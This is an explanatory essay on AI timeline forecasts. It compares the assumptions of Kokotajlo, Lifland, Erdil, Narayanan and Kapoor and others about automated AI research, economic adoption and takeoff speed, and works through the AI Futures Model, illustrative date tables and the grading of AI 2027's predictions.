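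Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computing, existing chips would be enough to make it vastly superhuman. He expected companies to automate AI research before AI could learn that efficiently, by using far more data and practice to compensate.

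Patel (2025) was still skeptical in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observed that companies were training skills into their models one after another, and he thought this approach would soon be pointless if they were close to an AI that learns as people do. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

By November 2026 he had changed his forecast but not his diagnosis. He now expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and he expects them to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If human-like learning is six years away at the normal pace, as his old date of 2032 implies, research at six times that pace would achieve it in one year.

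### Tasks that are easy for people

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers were good at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things a toddler can do, such as recognizing a face or walking across a room. The usual explanation of this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is that our ability to see and move evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while our ability to calculate has had hardly any time to evolve, so we are bad at calculation and it seems hard to us.

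Erdil applies the same idea to office work. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks like searching the web and writing reports, which OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects AI's advantage in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it moves into work that suits the human brain better. Recent AIs fit this pattern because they produce long chains of reasoning before each answer or action.

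The argument leaves open whether AIs will be able to do these tasks, but it suggests that they may be no faster or cheaper than people when they first succeed, which matters greatly to an employer. If so, the coders in *AI 2027*, which work at 30 times human speed, would be a poor guide to how fast AI managers or social workers would be.

By this reasoning, physical work should take longest to automate, but Erdil expects AI to become capable of it before long. In a conversation with Patel and Kokotajlo in late November 2026, he predicted that within a year AI would control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store.

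### Whether automated researchers would remove these obstacles

Kokotajlo told Patel that he expects data inefficiency and similar weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated. The argument is that poor memory, inefficient learning and weak self-assessment are problems that AI researchers work on, and the human brain shows that they can be solved, so a company with a huge number of excellent automated researchers should solve them much sooner.

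This reply is more convincing when progress requires better algorithms than when it requires time spent in the world. Suppose six years of work at the normal pace separate a SAR from TED-AI, and automated researchers work six times as fast. If they can speed up all of the work, it takes one year. If one of the six years is unavoidable waiting, for example for the results of long projects at real firms, the other five shrink to ten months and the total is almost two years. If three of the years are waiting, the total is three and a half.

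A forecaster who expects a gap of a decade or more must therefore believe either that most of the work takes place outside the lab or that automated research speeds up much less than Kokotajlo expects. Erdil believes both, giving weight to shortages of experiment compute and real-world data. Lambert instead doubts that easier tinkering will change the models much.

Nobody has direct evidence about this step, since no SAR exists. Over six years, language models have become better at almost everything, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But they have remained poor at learning from experience, even though any company that fixed this would make a fortune, and that supports Erdil's. Lifland and colleagues gave 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 while calling a SAR in 2027 only likely, so most of them must expect a short gap between the two.

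### Erdil's case from revenue and computing power

Erdil's positive case for later dates starts with revenue. In April 2025 he wrote that no test measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and that people who forecast early dates were extrapolating a vague sense of how impressive AI had become. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, especially that of NVIDIA, which designs most AI chips and publishes its accounts every quarter.

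He first estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, and he cut this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown by a fairly constant amount, roughly $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take about 250 years.

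Erdil thought the truth lay between these. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year through the 1990s but, after inflation, had doubled at most twice since 2000. So he assumed that growth would slow by about 30% with each doubling. The table, which starts from $100 billion a year and a first doubling that takes one year, shows how much this assumption matters.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
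|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (the same dollar increase each year) | about 200 |

A slowdown of 10% per doubling adds only about three years, so Erdil's claim that any slowdown at all would put full automation decades away is too strong. The starting speed also matters, since the 33 years become 19 if the first doubling takes seven months instead of a year.

The $20 trillion threshold is also debatable, because it depends on buyers paying as much for AI labor as they now pay people. If AI companies compete on price, they could automate all remote work while earning much less. With a threshold of $2 trillion and a 20% slowdown, the wait falls from 18 years to between six and seven.

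In his other calculation, Erdil assumes that AIs will at first need at least as much computing power as the people they replace, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data center chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, or as many as four million brains. In 20 years, if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total would be about 10^26, more than ten times that of all human brains combined. He considers this a natural point at which AI work might become more important than human work.

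He admitted that AIs have advantages people lack. A company can train one excellent AI, run many copies, and assign them to the most valuable jobs first. But he noted that these advantages already existed in 2025 and had not made AI unusually productive. The AI industry's revenue per top-end chip was only about $10,000 a year, close to the world's average output per person, and had not grown since ChatGPT appeared.

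The figure for the brain is the weakest number in the argument, because estimates of it differ by orders of magnitude. If the true figure is a tenth of the one used, the crossover comes more than three doublings of the chip supply sooner. The argument also has little bearing on TED-AI as the AI Futures Project defines it, since that definition doesn't require enough chips to automate every remote job at once. The argument is better evidence that the economy would change some years after a TED-AI existed.

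Even so, Erdil gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years. His dates are late because he expects broad automation to come before any explosive growth, while Kokotajlo expects the growth to come first.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on what happens after an AI gains an ability. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades, because a new method has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy, and each stage limits how fast that can happen.

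| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model | Finding ideas and testing them |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it, such as a code editor | Making the product reliable in real use |
| Adoption | People and firms start to use the products | Learning how to use them well |
| Adaptation | Firms, laws and professions change to suit them | Getting many people to agree on changes |

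The gap between an ability and a reliable product can be large. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about people, such as setting insurance prices and predicting reoffending. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

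Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires collective action. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. A smarter AI could design a better system within a day, but it couldn't make the agencies, airlines and unions accept it.

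For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They also thought that self-improving AI would change little, since better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Narayanan was more cautious in July 2026, when he told a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is right "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, perhaps from self-improvement. He still held that nothing a company achieves in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

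They also doubt that AI could go far beyond trained people in most fields, as it has in chess. But a TED-AI only has to match top experts, so someone could accept this limit and still expect a TED-AI soon.

### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Economists have a separate reason to expect slower growth, which applies even if firms adopt AI at once. In the 1960s William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. When other industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, so live music becomes relatively expensive and takes up a larger share of spending. In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI, arguing that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good AI becomes at other tasks.

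A simple version shows how strong the limit could be. Suppose AI does a share *s* of all work at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and everyone who did that work moves to the rest:

maximum rise in output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same measure economists use for labor and chips. If σ is zero, the economy requires every task in fixed proportions, while at 0.5 people can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another.

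| Share of work automated | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (remote jobs by American wages) | 1.9x | 3.4x |
| 75% | 4x | 16x |
| 95% | 20x | 400x |

If AI automates every remote job and nothing else, output could at most roughly double or triple. Spread over 30 years, this would add between two and four percentage points a year to growth, which would be remarkable but leave the economy recognizable. Spread over five years, it would add more than 12 points a year even if output only doubled. The calculation is generous because it assumes displaced accountants can become nurses or builders right away. It also ignores machines and buildings, which would limit growth further if they were scarce.

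The limit disappears as the share approaches 100%, so the economists' argument depends on AI remaining unable to do some essential work. Robots are the obvious challenge to this argument, because if a TED-AI can design good robots and run the factories that make them, the 46% in the table is only temporary.

Cotra thinks many arguments about AI dates are really about this period. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she suggests asking how fast physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, would improve if AI automated all scientific thinking in 2028. In the fastest view, AI improves itself for some months while little changes in the outside world, and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. In the "slow" view, AI must first automate the physical work of making chips and power, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years.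 Skeptics think AI would speed up science only modestly, or just keep it from slowing down. People in all three groups can give the same date for AGI.

### Whether AI will spread faster than earlier tools

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor should have studied individual users rather than institutions. Hospitals buying a sepsis predictor hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI spreads, and cautious institutions to follow or lose out.

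AI may also need less adaptation than earlier technologies did. Factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors, but a firm doesn't redesign its offices for a new employee, because the employee learns how things work there. If an AI could do the same, the firm could skip much of the adaptation stage. Patel's old complaint about learning on the job therefore matters to both links, since the same advance would bring TED-AI closer and help it spread. Copies of one AI working at thousands of firms could also share what they learned.

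Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that AI raised labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that it made each of those hours about 25% more productive. Most people with access to better models also didn't use them. Hardly any ChatGPT users tried its reasoning models in the first year, until GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically.

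That example supports both sides, because people ignored a better technology for a year and then a small change to the product greatly increased its use almost at once. Some delays in adoption are caused by awkward products and can end quickly, but delays caused by law or professional rules probably can't.

The AI Futures Project's scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. If that is right, slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though it would mean that most people saw little change until late.

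### What the figures from 2026 can show

Revenue is the best evidence that AI is spreading quickly. According to AI Futures Project's spring update, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. A reader of AI as Normal Technology argued that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate adoption, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of almost any companies before them. Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, since people have to pay. But buyers may only be experimenting, and many of them are other technology companies.

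Claude Code's revenue was also still tiny next to the wages at stake, at about one eight-thousandth of Erdil's $20 trillion. If it grew tenfold a year, as Todd estimated for Anthropic as a whole, it would reach $20 trillion in just under four years. Revenue can't keep growing that fast for long unless AI takes over a large part of office work, so either the growth will slow soon or Erdil's dates are much too late, and we can't tell which from the 2026 figures.

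Usage inside AI companies has grown even faster. The heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 of AI a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 a day by the end of August, according to figures Patel cites. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Slow adoption is not holding these companies back. But their staff build the technology, have no regulator to satisfy and pay far less than the full price, so a law firm or a hospital is unlikely to adopt AI as quickly.

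Narayanan warned against reading too much into Anthropic's chart. He wrote that delegating a task to AI differs from automating it, and that automating tasks differs from automating the whole process or making faster progress. The highest level of automation on the chart was still at zero. Even if AI eventually does every task that someone can specify, he expects people to keep doing the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

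Narayanan's main evidence comes from programming, where AI has gone furthest. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would soar and companies would no longer need engineers. By September 2026, he wrote, AI was writing nearly all the code on many teams, but they still employed engineers and were releasing software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. This is evidence that automating a job's most visible task doesn't automate the job, but it is weaker evidence about a TED-AI, which by definition could do the rest of the job too.

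For the same reason, employment figures aren't much evidence for either camp yet. A company can keep its engineers because it needs them, because it expects to need them, or because firing people is unpleasant. Layoffs are just as ambiguous, since a company that is losing money may prefer to blame AI for them. Even the fast scenario has normal unemployment as late as October 2027, so both camps would have predicted ordinary job numbers in 2026. Those numbers would be much more informative if a TED-AI existed and firms still hardly changed whom they hired.

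### What the two camps agreed on

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their view was hard to combine with that of *AI 2027* because the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They also said they were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement organized by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. The magazine *Asterisk* published the statement later that year.

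The two groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until something like "strong AGI" exists, and that a strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They expected AIs to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon while still failing regularly at ordinary tasks, and thought strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad. They also supported more transparency from AI companies and more expertise in government.

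The two sides agree about strong AGI more than they first appear to. Kokotajlo's group accepted that present-day AI spreads through the economy in familiar ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a sufficiently capable AI would be an exception. They still disagreed about whether such an AI was coming soon. The spread of today's chatbots is poor evidence for either side of that question. We could tell much more from whether AIs begin to learn a job the way a new employee does.

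## How different assumptions produce different dates

Two forecasters can accept every measurement in METR's November report and still predict SAR arrival dates that are years apart. To get from today's pace to a date, they also have to guess how much work remains and how the pace will change.

### From a pace to a date

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace, counting from December 2026. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) At 1x, it arrives in December 2030. A steady 1.1x cuts the wait to 4 ÷ 1.1, or about 3.6 years, so it arrives in about August 2030. At a steady 2x, it arrives in December 2028.

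If the pace itself doubles every year, the calculation needs a logarithm:

years to milestone = log2(1 + 0.69 × W ÷ p)

W is the remaining work, in years at the old pace, p is the pace today, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At a starting pace of 2x, four years of work take 1.25 years, which gives March 2028. During the first year, the pace rises from 2x to 4x and 2.9 years of work get done. The remaining 1.1 years of work take three months.

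| Work left at the old pace | Steady 1x | Steady 1.1x | Steady 2x | 1x, doubling yearly | 2x, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Dec 2028 | Oct 2028 | Dec 2027 | Mar 2028 | Sep 2027 |
| 4 years | Dec 2030 | Aug 2030 | Dec 2028 | Nov 2028 | Mar 2028 |
| 8 years | Dec 2034 | Mar 2034 | Dec 2030 | Aug 2029 | Nov 2028 |
| 16 years | Dec 2042 | Jun 2041 | Dec 2034 | Jul 2030 | Aug 2029 |

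If a milestone needs four more years of work at a 1x pace, a forecaster who assumes the pace starts at 1x and doubles every year will predict a date about a month earlier than one who assumes a steady 2x. In this case, the growth of the multiplier matters about as much as its level today. The level matters more if two years of work remain, and the growth matters more if eight years remain.

If a forecaster expects the pace to keep doubling, the predicted date also depends less on how much work remains. In the last column, two to 16 years of work ends between September 2027 and August 2029. At a steady 2x, the same range of work spreads the dates over seven years.

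The multiplier could also fall. If Anthropic's 2x came from a burst of extra chips and lasted only one more year, four years of work would end in December 2029, a year later than at a steady 2x.

### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its model to calculate how the pace will change instead of assuming it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the December 2025 version, and Thomas Kwa of METR summarized its equations in a comment. The model tracks effective compute over time and estimates what AI can do at each level.

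In the first stage, coding automation, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The authors set the top of the curve at 105%, so that AI can do all coding tasks, and becomes an AC, at some finite level of effective compute. In this version they used the time horizon only to estimate that level, by extending METR's trend to the horizon they thought an AC would need.

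In the model, more coding labor speeds up experiments, but with sharply diminishing returns. A hundred times as much labor counts as only about ten times the speed. The model then combines that speed with experiment compute at an elasticity of about 0.87, so limited compute reduces the gain further. The estimate of how far coding alone could go was very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2x to about 200x for the speed of research with unlimited coders.

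Research taste drives the second stage. With Lifland's settings, the experiments chosen by a researcher at the 99.9th percentile are worth 3.7 times as much as those chosen by the median researcher. An AI takes over the choices of any staff whose taste is worse than its own. By these figures, an AI with median taste raises the company's average by only about 12%, while an AI as good as the top researcher more than triples it. The model extends the same curve beyond the human range, though Kwa had no idea whether that was valid. On that curve, an AI nine standard deviations above the median, better than any researcher ever observed, would have ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's.

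In the third stage, better taste and faster experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute, which improves coding and taste again. With Lifland's settings, taste alone could keep this loop accelerating, with no extra chips or coders, in 38% of runs. In the median case it could not, and each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at the *AI 2027* rate and 45 months at the new model's median rate. Takeoff in the new model is faster than the 45-month figure suggests, because the model also counts growth in compute.

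The stages affect each other's timing. If the AC comes late, the model also predicts a slower takeoff, because it assumes spending on chips will have slowed by then. When Kwa changed how quickly the time horizon steepens, the wait from AC to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four. Kokotajlo was not sure this link is right. He suspected a late AC might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because so many chips would have accumulated.

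### Why the new model gave later dates

The AI Futures Project reported that its new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had, in large part because it predicted smaller speedups before that point. To find the causes, the team compared single runs with every input set to Lifland's median. These runs forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an older and harder milestone than full coding automation. The *AI 2027* time-horizon model gave a date of January 2027, or September 2028 without a steepening trend, and the new model gave December 2031. The team divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

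| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedups from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

Two corrections make up the largest item. The old model treated a permanent 2x uplift to research as a permanent doubling of progress, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. It also overestimated how much AIs partway to the milestone would speed up research. If a superhuman coder would speed up research 9x, the old model assigned a 3x speedup to an AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The new model assigns much less. A bug caused about half of this second difference, and the choice of curve caused the rest.

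The team was clearly right to add diminishing returns, but its lower speedups for intermediate AIs now look more doubtful. In December 2025, Lifland's settings implied that AI was speeding up software research by only 1.1x. Eleven months later, the team estimated from METR's report that AI had raised Anthropic's overall pace to 1.7x. If that estimate is right, the team probably overcorrected and should remove some of the two years it added to its forecast.

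### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

By the summer of 2026, the model's weakest part was its dependence on the time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Kwa, pointed out that changing only the setting for how fast doublings get easier could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. In August the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways of estimating the effective compute that an AC requires, and each forecaster now uses a weighted mix of all three.

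In the uplift version, the forecaster enters today's coding uplift and how fast the gain is doubling. These two numbers determine the shape of the automation curve, which the model uses to calculate the point where AI can do all the coding. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate how long a task an AC can complete.

The revenue version links the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer to its score on the ECI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year's progress at the pace the group assumed in August. The group expects growth to slow and uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year. It then guesses what revenue a company would have just after building an AC. At a steady growth rate, the sum is simple:

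years to AC = log(required revenue ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The following waits are illustrative and start from $100 billion a year.

| Revenue when the AC arrives | Tenfold growth a year | Sixfold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 12 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| $10 trillion | 24 months | 31 months | 50 months |

Because the model ties revenue to ECI points instead of dates, the wait for an AC gets shorter if AI speeds up research and longer if data center construction slows. The model leaves out other factors that affect revenue, such as profit margins and the share of chips a company uses to serve customers. A company could double its revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would not make an AC arrive sooner.

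Lifland had been skeptical of forecasting from revenue the previous December. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he objected that OpenAI's revenue and NVIDIA's give different answers, and that growth usually slows as startups get bigger. Kokotajlo gave some weight to a cruder version of the method, which extrapolates AI revenue until it makes up most of the world economy and gives a date in the early 2030s. The August method is better because it needs a much shorter extrapolation, but the required revenue is still a guess.

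All three methods gave similar dates for the AC. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same person chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have leaned toward their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

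The August version also allows time for retraining. A better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a model with it. If training takes three months, an improvement found in January cannot help with research before April, however fast the AIs think. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, but it has little effect on a forecast in which takeoff takes years.

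Another fix removed double counting. The old code treated recent progress as entirely human-made, then added AI's contribution to future progress. By August, AI was already contributing to the recent trend, so the old method would have produced dates that were too early.

### Where Kokotajlo and Lifland differ

In April 2026, Lifland's median was about two years later than Kokotajlo's for the AC and about four years later for TED-AI, so about half of the TED-AI gap arises before the AC and half after.

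Among the inputs that determine when the AC arrives, forecasters disagreed most about the time horizon it would need. Lifland's estimate in the December model was 125 years at 80% reliability, while Kokotajlo had lowered his to one year by April. No human has ever done a 125-year task, so Lifland's number is a large allowance for what METR's tests leave out. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AI would need to automate most coding, and Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too much for that.

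The difference matters less than it seems, because both men expected each doubling to be easier than the last. A rough reconstruction starts from Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon in February 2026 and uses Lifland's estimate that each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. It assumes that Kokotajlo would accept the 8% and that Lifland had kept his figure of 125 years.

| Source of the gap | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Illustrative effect on the AC date |
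|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time | 4 months | 4.5 months | 4 months |
| Horizon needed for an AC | 1 year | 125 years | 10 months |
| Adjustments outside the model, and everything else | – | – | about 10 months |

The simple formula gives July 2028 with Kokotajlo's inputs, close to his published median of mid-2028, and September 2029 with Lifland's. If all doublings took equally long, the difference in required horizon would add about 31 months instead of ten. A high requirement therefore delays the forecast date much less for someone who expects each doubling to be shorter than the last.

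Forecasters can also reject both the steep curve and the long horizon. A physicist who commented on the model argued that the trend should stay exponential and that an AI would be superhuman well before its horizon reached 100 years. In its replies, the AI Futures Project called that combination reasonable. Kokotajlo had tested the exponential trend alone in December 2025. With a constant doubling time and his other inputs unchanged, the AC arrived five years later, in 2034. With a constant doubling time of four months, the faster pace of recent models, it arrived in 2030.

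After the AC, the most influential input is how fast AI's research taste improves. Lifland's median has been 2.3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace since August, up from 2.1, while Kokotajlo's is 3. Both now assume that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. At that ratio, a year of such progress multiplies the value of AI's choices by 2.8 for Lifland and 3.8 for Kokotajlo. After two years the factors are about 8 and 15, and the faster research brings further gains in taste sooner. This probably explains much of the gap between their forecasts for the period after the AC. Lifland also expects that period to start later, when compute is growing more slowly, which explains some of the rest.

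New evidence could narrow this disagreement. Lifland raised his figure because of preliminary results from a forthcoming P-Zero Research evaluation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. The tasks had answers that researchers could verify, so the results provide little evidence about how well the model would choose a research direction when nobody will know for years whether it was right.

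### What the forecasters change by hand

Both men adjust the model's output. Lifland's biggest adjustment adds time for errors he has not found. He makes it because of his experience with the *AI 2027* model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder. He chose 2030 instead, and in August that still looked closer to the truth. He now adds less time because the team has tested the new model more thoroughly.

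He also adds time for possible data shortages. In the model, data improves in step with algorithms, but companies may struggle to produce enough long, realistic training tasks, especially where synthetic data is a poor substitute. In December 2025, his adjustments added more than a year to the model's date for the AC.

Lifland adjusts in the other direction for the period after the AC. The model leaves out AIs that design better chips, build more of them and automate the rest of the economy, all of which could shorten takeoff. He also expects companies with unlimited AI labor to choose research that needs fewer chips. Halstead, who joined the August forecast, made similar changes but set a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for slow steps that nobody has thought of. Halstead also cut the probability of an AC by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

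Kokotajlo has adjusted the model's dates less consistently. In one version of the December post, he adds a year to them, which puts the AC in 2030, but the group's later list gives his median as late 2029. In August he shifted the model's date earlier by one month.

Unknown errors are a good reason to widen a forecast, but a weaker reason to move it later. The errors in the *AI 2027* model happened to make its dates too early. The August model's dates seem to have been too late, since it assigned a very low probability to the speedup that the team inferred three months later. Adding a year for unknown errors would have moved the forecast further from that result.

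### A model with eight inputs

Kwa's February note tests how much of this detail the forecast needs. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and his has eight. He leaves out research taste, the time horizon and any point at which AI does all the work. The ratio of automated to unautomated research tasks simply rises with effective compute:

automated ÷ unautomated ∝ (effective compute)^v

Speed follows Amdahl's law, so researchers can work up to 100 times as fast when 99% of their work is automated. The model's median date for 99% automation was in 2032.

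The main uncertainty is v, which determines how much automation each gain in capability brings. Kwa's range implies that going from 50% to 73% automation could take from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. If AI could do 40% of the work in January 2026 and effective compute grows at a constant 13x a year, roughly his starting rate, 99% automation comes in December 2028 at the 4.5x end of the range and in March 2034 at the 67x end. These dates are illustrative, since in the full model growth speeds up with automation and slows as ideas get harder to find.

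Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That is a strong claim to base on a model he wrote up in about 15 hours, with educated guesses as inputs. But the model does show that a date in the early 2030s requires neither a steepening time horizon nor superhuman taste. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in the 2040s has to explain what stops the growth in compute and algorithms, or why that growth stops leading to more automation.

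### Three sets of assumptions

The next table shows what three sets of assumptions imply for the wider economy. All the figures are illustrative, and none of the cases is assigned a probability. The last date is for transformative AI.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work left before a SAR, at the old pace | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Pace until the SAR | 2x, doubling yearly | steady 2x | steady 1.1x |
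| SAR | September 2027 | December 2028 | March 2034 |
| Further work before TED-AI, at the old pace | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Pace after the SAR | 8x | 4x | 2x |
| Extra waiting that AI cannot shorten | none | 1 year | 4 years |
| TED-AI | March 2028 | March 2031 | March 2041 |
| Time for the economy to change | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| Transformative AI | March 2029 | March 2036 | March 2056 |

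The fast case is close to Kokotajlo's view. Its last step follows the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, Lifland told AXRP, an intelligence explosion in 2027 leads to an industrial explosion in 2028, with robots building more robots. The 8x pace is Forethought's median estimate for software progress just after full automation. Applying it to all progress overstates the pace, because chips would not improve eight times as fast. But keeping the pace constant after the SAR, as the table does, may understate it, because Forethought thought it about 60% likely that software progress would at first keep accelerating.

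In the middle case, METR's doubling holds but is not assumed to compound. In the slow case, most of the acceleration is temporary, and automation also faces the delays that Erdil, Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside the lab.

Forecasters can mix these assumptions, sometimes with results their camp would not expect. If the slow forecaster accepts a 2x pace that doubles yearly but changes nothing else, the SAR moves from March 2034 to November 2028. TED-AI still takes another seven years, arriving in November 2035, and the economy does not change until 2050. If the fast forecaster accepts only the four years of unavoidable waiting, the SAR still arrives in September 2027, but TED-AI is delayed until March 2032, a year later than in the middle case.

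## Track records, expert panels and how wide a forecast should be

A reader who can't judge the assumptions might instead look at whose earlier forecasts came true, though this is easier for some forecasters than for others. *AI 2027* gave numbers and months for its predictions, so readers could start checking them within a year. Someone who expects full automation in the 2040s has made fewer claims that can be checked yet.

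### How the authors graded their scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction from the AI 2027 scenario a pace multiplier. If a quantity reaches some level in six months in the scenario but takes a year in reality, its multiplier is 0.5x. Their overall result in February 2026 was about 0.65x, or 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Reality |
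|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how the forecasters averaged. Grouping related predictions first gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally, which they thought was a worse guide, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The measured pace also depends on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon had grown slightly faster (1.04x) than in a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model at the scenario's speed, but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

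The group converted the multiplier into dates by stretching the scenario's timeline. In the original, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the interval becomes 32 to 51 months after publication, so takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of roughly 70–90%.

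Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and coding agents became much more useful. The record for 2026 is more mixed. The scenario's forecasters thought its account of coding automation in early 2026 was very close. But AI 2027 also predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, and the forecasters saw no sign of that. They also doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company. Their biggest numerical error was predicting that the public would care more about AI, since the poll they had chosen showed no increase at all.

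Authors who grade their own forecasts choose the measures, the weights and, where nobody can observe the truth, the answers. In August the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, which removed the SWE-bench miss. But it also published a spreadsheet of the predictions, so critics can redo the calculations. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had given later dates for the original project, saw much the same early evidence as light support for their view that takeoff would be much slower. One of their reasons was that Anthropic, which seemed the most focused on speeding up its own research, was also the most likely to slow down for safety.

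### Newman and the 17% figure

Steve Newman thought the 65% made the scenario look more accurate than it was. In Second Thoughts, he argued that it mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, while the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development. The authors' own grade on that measure was 17%.

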